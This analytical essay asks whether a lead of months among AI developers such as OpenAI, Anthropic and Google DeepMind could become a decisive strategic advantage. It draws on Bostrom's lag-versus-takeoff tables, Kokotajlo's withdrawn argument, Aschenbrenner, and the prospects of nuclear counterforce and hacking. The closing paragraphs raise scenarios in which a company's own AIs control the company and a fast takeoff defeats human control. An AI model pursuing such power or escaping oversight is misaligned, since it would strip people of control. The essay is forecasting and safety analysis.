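The single-winner version of the forecast has had an early test. Google DeepMind had the top model at the end of November 2025, but OpenAI had overtaken it by late April 2026. Someone applying the forecast to 2025 models alone would have counted Anthropic among the companies too far behind to catch up, but by June 2026 it was level with OpenAI at the front.

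For the second version, the leading group is OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which between them trained the best models of 2025 and 2026. Outsiders have stayed a fairly steady few months behind. If an outsider is still four to ten months behind in 2028, the forecast will remain undecided, because the outsider will have neither caught up nor fallen hopelessly behind. Anthropic could claim to have been right only if the gap grew.

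Newcomers have the worst prospects. The 2023 newcomers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral and xAI have all passed GPT-4, but none has held first place. The cost of entry has since risen sharply. Anthropic's presentation estimated that its frontier model would need about 10²⁵ operations, which TechCrunch thought was several orders of magnitude more than any existing model had used. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released three weeks earlier, had already used twice that. Anthropic had planned to spend $1 billion in total over 18 months, but its research computing alone cost almost ten times that in six months of 2026. If new companies can't enter the market, high costs will be the main reason, but those costs would protect three close rivals as well as they would protect a single leader.

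The forecast can't be fully scored until the end of 2028. So far, it seems wrong about any single company, probably right about newcomers, and undecided for cases in between.

### Whether the compounding has only begun

The best objection to this evidence is that it covers the wrong years. In 2023 OpenAI's revenue was a few hundred million dollars and investors were paying for nearly everything, so a lead in customers could not have paid for a lead in chips. No developer earned enough from sales to pay for research on this scale until 2026. On this view, sales have been able to fund a technical lead for only about a year, so the earlier rivalry is weak evidence about whether being first in the market keeps a company ahead.

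A second form of the reply is that the loop that mattered was always AI research, not sales. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's 2023 sentence as an example of the belief that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the others can only grow. Similarly, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is to close the loop of recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. On this view, sales matter mainly because they pay for chips until the research loop takes over.

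Market shares can test the argument about revenue but not the one about research, which depends on how far AI speeds up its own development. The first results on revenue are mixed. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grew in dollars between the second and third quarters, but its revenue slipped from 1.73 to 1.70 times OpenAI's. Its adjusted profit margin fell from 19% to 15%, mostly because of the expensive short-term computing. Anthropic also told investors to expect slower growth.

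Two quarters are too few to tell whether sales have begun to compound. If they have, Anthropic's lead in revenue should turn into a lead in computing power during 2027 and then into better models, while OpenAI's investors grow tired of covering its losses. Pejic already expects something like this and describes AI as a race between Anthropic and Google, with access to capital as the main barrier. If he is right, OpenAI will fall behind despite having entered the market first with ChatGPT.

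## Whether a lead of months could become a decisive advantage

Leads of a few months have so far brought AI companies customers and investment, but no power to stop their rivals. The forecast's sixth premise is that a leader could turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage. This seems obvious if one AI goes from human level to far beyond it within a week, but much less so if several companies are a few months apart and all are speeding up.

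### Comparing the lag with the length of the takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the lag, which is the time the second project needs to reach the leader's current level, with the takeoff, which is the time an AI needs to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff is shorter than the lag, the leader finishes its takeoff before any other project begins one. As a guide to likely lags, Bostrom used six technologies in which the United States and the Soviet Union competed.

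| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
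| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The lags depend on what counts as catching up. The 36-month lag for the fusion bomb ends with the first Soviet two-stage weapon, although the Soviet Union had tested a bomb containing some fusion fuel in 1953. The one-month lag for human spaceflight ends with Alan Shepard's flight, which did not go into orbit. The first American reached orbit ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

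Bostrom concluded that a leading project is typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A takeoff of hours, days or weeks would therefore almost certainly involve one project at a time, and a takeoff of many years or decades would probably involve several. A takeoff of intermediate length could involve one or several. In late October 2026 the three leading companies were about two months apart, and Chinese developers have been about seven months behind on average. With those gaps, a takeoff of a few weeks would involve only one company, while a takeoff of two years, the longest Yudkowsky allowed, would include all of these developers.

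Two projects can also have overlapping takeoffs and still end up far apart in capability. Bostrom imagined a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months of slow progress until the AI does most of the work of improving itself, then three months of very fast progress. If one project starts six months before the next, it finishes three months before its rival reaches the fast part. He compared them to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first reaches the top and starts down the other side.

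Bostrom also thought that followers might stop benefiting from a leader's work if the leader got too far ahead, because it might have moved to methods that their systems could not use. He expected that a rival might take many months to switch to a better approach, even if it could watch the leader closely. At today's smaller gaps, followers have been quicker than that. DeepSeek had a reasoning model online ten weeks after OpenAI's first. Nobody has been far enough ahead to test whether a very large gap would make copying harder.

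### Four months ahead and ten times faster

Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its only serious rival when its AI takes over its research, and its progress then becomes ten times faster. The rival continues at the old pace and needs four months to reach the point where the leader's speedup began. By then the leader has made as much progress as it used to make in 40 months. For comparison, the best public model 40 months before December 2026 was GPT-4.

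The rival now automates its own research and speeds up tenfold too. It stays four months behind because it repeats each of the leader's steps four months later, and the gap in ability stays at 40 months of progress at the old pace. The leader therefore has a much larger advantage in ability than before, but no more time to use it.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Months until the rival reaches the leader's starting point | Gap at that moment, in months of former progress |
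|---|---|---|
| Each developer speeds up tenfold when it reaches the same point | 4 | 40 |
| The tenfold pace lasts two months, then drops to twofold | 4 | 24 |
| The rival moves three times as fast from the beginning | 1.3 | 13 |
| AI supplies ten times the research labour, but no extra chips | 4 | 14 |
| The pace only doubles | 4 | 8 |

If the speed-up fades, perhaps because the AI has used up the easy ideas, the leader has only a short time to use its lead. The gap is 24 months when the rival automates its research, but two months later it has shrunk to eight months, because the rival is quickly working through the easy ideas while the leader has slowed down.

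The rival can also shorten the lag by speeding up at a lower level of ability than the leader did, which it could do by renting the leader's AI or copying its methods. If the rival follows the same path later, the lag stays at four months no matter how early the speed-up begins.

The row on chips uses the formula that Kwa attributes to Ryan Greenblatt, in which ten times the labour with the same computing power makes research about 3.5 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, the AI would have to supply about 66 times the labour. Under this formula, a rival could also overtake the leader. A rival with twice the leader's chips would move 1.37 times as fast as the leader once it had automated its own research, and would catch up about 11 months later.

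Only the last row resembles what people have observed. METR thinks Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but that people still do essential parts of the research. At that pace, a two-month lead equals four months of progress at the old pace, which is far too little to dominate anyone.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a leader might not need a sudden jump. He started from Paul Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project or one AI would gain the ability to take over the world at 30% or more, even if Christiano was right about the speed. Many people had taken Christiano's forecast to mean that no single project could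 win.

He claimed that at several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating everyone else combined in 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take between 0.3 and 3 years. A lead of that length should then be enough for a decisive advantage, and such leads are fairly common in technology.

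He also had to explain how the leader would stay ahead of a world that makes more discoveries in total. In his model, each project can use every public idea plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private ideas has the most ideas overall. He thought that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research, and that investors would fund the project. England had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he considered a whole economy much leakier than one company.

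In his illustration, a one-year lead narrows to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so over much of that range the leader would fall short of the 30-year lead he said was required.

### The mistake in the argument

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in January 2021. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in private ideas with a lead measured in time. If everybody discovers ideas ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many private ideas to stay three years ahead.

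He illustrated this with two identical cars that enter a motorway slip road three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. This is what happens in the first row of the table above, where each developer speeds up through its own work. If 90% of the acceleration came instead from a strong wind that pushed both cars equally, the distance between them would grow only a little, and the time between them would shrink a lot.

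The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. If public ideas made both developers in the worked example ten times faster on the same day, the rival would still be behind by about four months of progress at the old pace, but it would cover that distance in about 12 days. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

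A commenter asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the number of ideas rather than on time, and Kokotajlo thought it might. The original argument still fails under that measure, because acceleration that everyone shares hardly increases the leader's advantage in ideas either. Under both measures, the leader has to produce a large part of its own acceleration. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to dominate, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

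Since about April 2024, the frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen nearly twice as fast as before, partly because of reasoning models. This offers a small test of whether each developer speeds up only through its own work. If so, the Chinese lag should have stayed the same in months and nearly doubled in points. Instead, it halved in months and hardly changed in points, as we would expect if a shared cause had sped up Chinese developers and the leaders at the same time.

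This is evidence that rivals can close a lead, at least for advances of the kind developers have made so far. The early scores are uncertain, though, and people, not AI, invented reasoning models, whose basic method rivals quickly learned. If an AI made discoveries inside one company and the company kept them secret, which has not happened yet, rivals would find it much harder to catch up.

### How fast months would have to pass

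In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that if AI improves itself very quickly, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". He also argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but its equipment was 20 to 30 years behind. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

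It is easy to calculate how fast AI would have to advance for a given lead to equal 20 or 30 years of progress at the former pace.

| Lead | Speed-up needed for 20 years' worth | Speed-up needed for 30 years' worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 120 times | 180 times |
| 4 months | 60 times | 90 times |
| 7 months | 34 times | 51 times |
| 1 year | 20 times | 30 times |
| 3 years | 7 times | 10 times |

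The leader would also have to keep up that pace for at least as long as its lead. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a century of progress compressed into a decade, a tenfold speed-up. At that rate, a lead of two to three years would be worth 20 to 30 years, matching the coalition's advantage over Iraq. A seven-month lead, the average American lead over China, would be worth about six years. Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of months therefore requires much faster progress than the century in a decade that he also describes.

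Even a lead of decades doesn't always settle a conflict. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, many of the Taliban's weapons were left over from the war against the Soviet Union, which had ended in 1989. The Taliban lost power within weeks but regained it 20 years later. A power that wants to rule the world has to control territory as well as defeat armies.

Aschenbrenner also suggests that the first superintelligent systems might give a decisive advantage by themselves, without decades of new weapons, because they could disable an enemy's forces by hacking them. Whether this is possible depends on what a better AI can do before anyone builds anything new.

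### From better AI to better weapons

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would bring dominance. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), they number successive levels of AI capability and consider the idea that some level gives its owner control over everyone at the level below. They find it more plausible that a leader at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

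This objection is strong against anyone who thinks of superintelligence as a finishing line. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who expects AI to pass through several levels within months. He and his critics disagree mainly about whether a short lead would amount to one level or 15. That depends on how fast AI can improve itself, which remains uncertain.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that, even if the gap is large, military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, and that robotics has progressed slowly. An AI might design a better drone in an afternoon, but its owner would still need factories and materials to build a million of them and trained units to use them. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories but acknowledges that many frictions could cause delays.

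Hacking is the quickest way to turn a lead in AI into power, because software doesn't have to be built in a factory. It is also the only part of the dispute with much recent evidence. Claude Mythos Preview's jump in exploiting software flaws shows that a sudden lead in hacking is possible. It doesn't show that such a lead could disable a state, because Anthropic used its head start to let partners repair their systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even countries with leading hackers have rarely used them to do severe, targeted damage in wartime. They also think the balance between attack and defence could shift as AI improves.

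A leader can also lose its advantage to theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally place AI companies at security level two or three out of five, where level five means withstanding the most determined attacks by the best-equipped states. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at the major companies believe China has probably already got into their systems. In the worked example, a rival that stole the leader's model after three months would immediately gain the equivalent of 31 months of progress at the former pace, although it would need enough chips to use the model.

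### Nuclear deterrence

A state that wants to dominate the world has to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* counts a state as having a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at the same time and escape unacceptable damage. To do this, it would have to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, hit them accurately and shoot down any surviving missiles that were launched. The paper concludes that a first strike becomes feasible if AI makes large infrastructure in space much cheaper and speeds up military research, though rivals would be able to see the satellites being launched.

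Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could turn a lead of months into a decisive advantage. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and factories that make thousands of interceptors for each enemy warhead. He points to Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which defenders stopped about 99%. That was an excellent result against conventional missiles, but the same rate would let through three of 300 nuclear warheads.

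Other scholars expect deterrence to hold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. A rival a few months behind would have a very capable AI to help it hide submarines and build decoys. A much larger capability gap would make its countermeasures less reliable, but nobody can say how much less. No state has tried to disarm a nuclear rival with AI, so this part of the premise remains untested.

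Rendall and his co-authors add that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect states that are falling behind to consider sabotage, or missile strikes on data centres, before a leader can finish. Such attacks require a visible target and enough time to decide. Rivals would have both if the leader had an enormous data centre and its takeoff lasted two years, but a takeoff of three weeks might be over before a government understood what was happening.

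### What the American nuclear monopoly achieved

The closest precedent for a sudden lead in a decisive technology is the 49 months after July 1945 when only the United States had tested an atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, thought war was inevitable if the Soviet Union built an arsenal. He supported attacking first, according to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, but the government did not follow his advice.

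People still disagree about whether an American attack on the Soviet Union would have worked. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by Katja Grace (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it quickly built more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and most of its industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

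Production mattered as much as invention in the early nuclear arms race. In 1948, three years after the United States built its first atomic bomb, it still had fewer than a hundred, and it would have had to deliver them in slow bombers that Soviet fighters could attack. That arsenal was too small to make victory certain. This is evidence that a big technological lead can take years to become usable power. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an advanced AI might speed up production too, and because the United States never attacked, so we can't know what would have happened.

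### Companies and governments

The 2008 forecast was about a single project, which might be a company much smaller than any major country. In Grace's discussion, Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which implies output worth about $10 trillion a year. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

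The leading companies have since grown much larger. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it would need to grow about 150-fold to reach $10 trillion, which is still a huge increase but much less than 10,000-fold. This somewhat weakens the objection that the companies are too small.

Grace points out that an AI could do more than all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because many customers would be running copies of it for their own purposes. To gain that advantage, the developer would have to keep the best version for itself or retain control of the copies it sold.

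A government could also take over a company that seemed close to dominance, and Bostrom expected states to do so if they understood what was coming. Christiano expected states to matter more than companies because of their size. He thought a project with more computing power than all its rivals combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, which would make it a coalition of states rather than a company. He accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied in his 2021 review that a company could use AI-assisted lobbying and activism to gain control of its government without fighting it, and that by then the company's own AIs might control the company.

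That last possibility changes who would hold the advantage. The forecasts of national dominance that Amadori and colleagues describe assume that the builders of a superintelligence can control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a very fast takeoff, which would do most to turn a short lead into a decisive one, would also make control most likely to fail. In 2008, Yudkowsky already expected that outcome.
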